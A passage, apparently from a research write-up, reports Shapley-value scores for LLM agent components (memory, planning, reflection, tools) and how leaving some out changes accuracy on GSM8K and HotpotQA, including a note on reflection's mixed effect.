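| Memory | −0.016 | +0.015 |
| Planning | −0.029 | −0.057 |

The scores helped identify which additions to leave out. On GSM8K, the agent solved 24% of the problems with all five additions, 42% with only the four that had positive scores, and 43% with the best combination. On HotpotQA, averaged over ten repeated experiments, the agent scored 0.177 with all five, 0.220 with the three that had positive scores, and 0.233 with tools alone.

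But reflection can affect an agent's results on HotpotQA even though its Shapley score there is almost zero. Adding it to an agent that had only tools lowered the average score from 0.233 to 0.193. In a single experiment with the larger Llama-3.1-70B, adding it raised the agent's score from 0.369 to 0.441.
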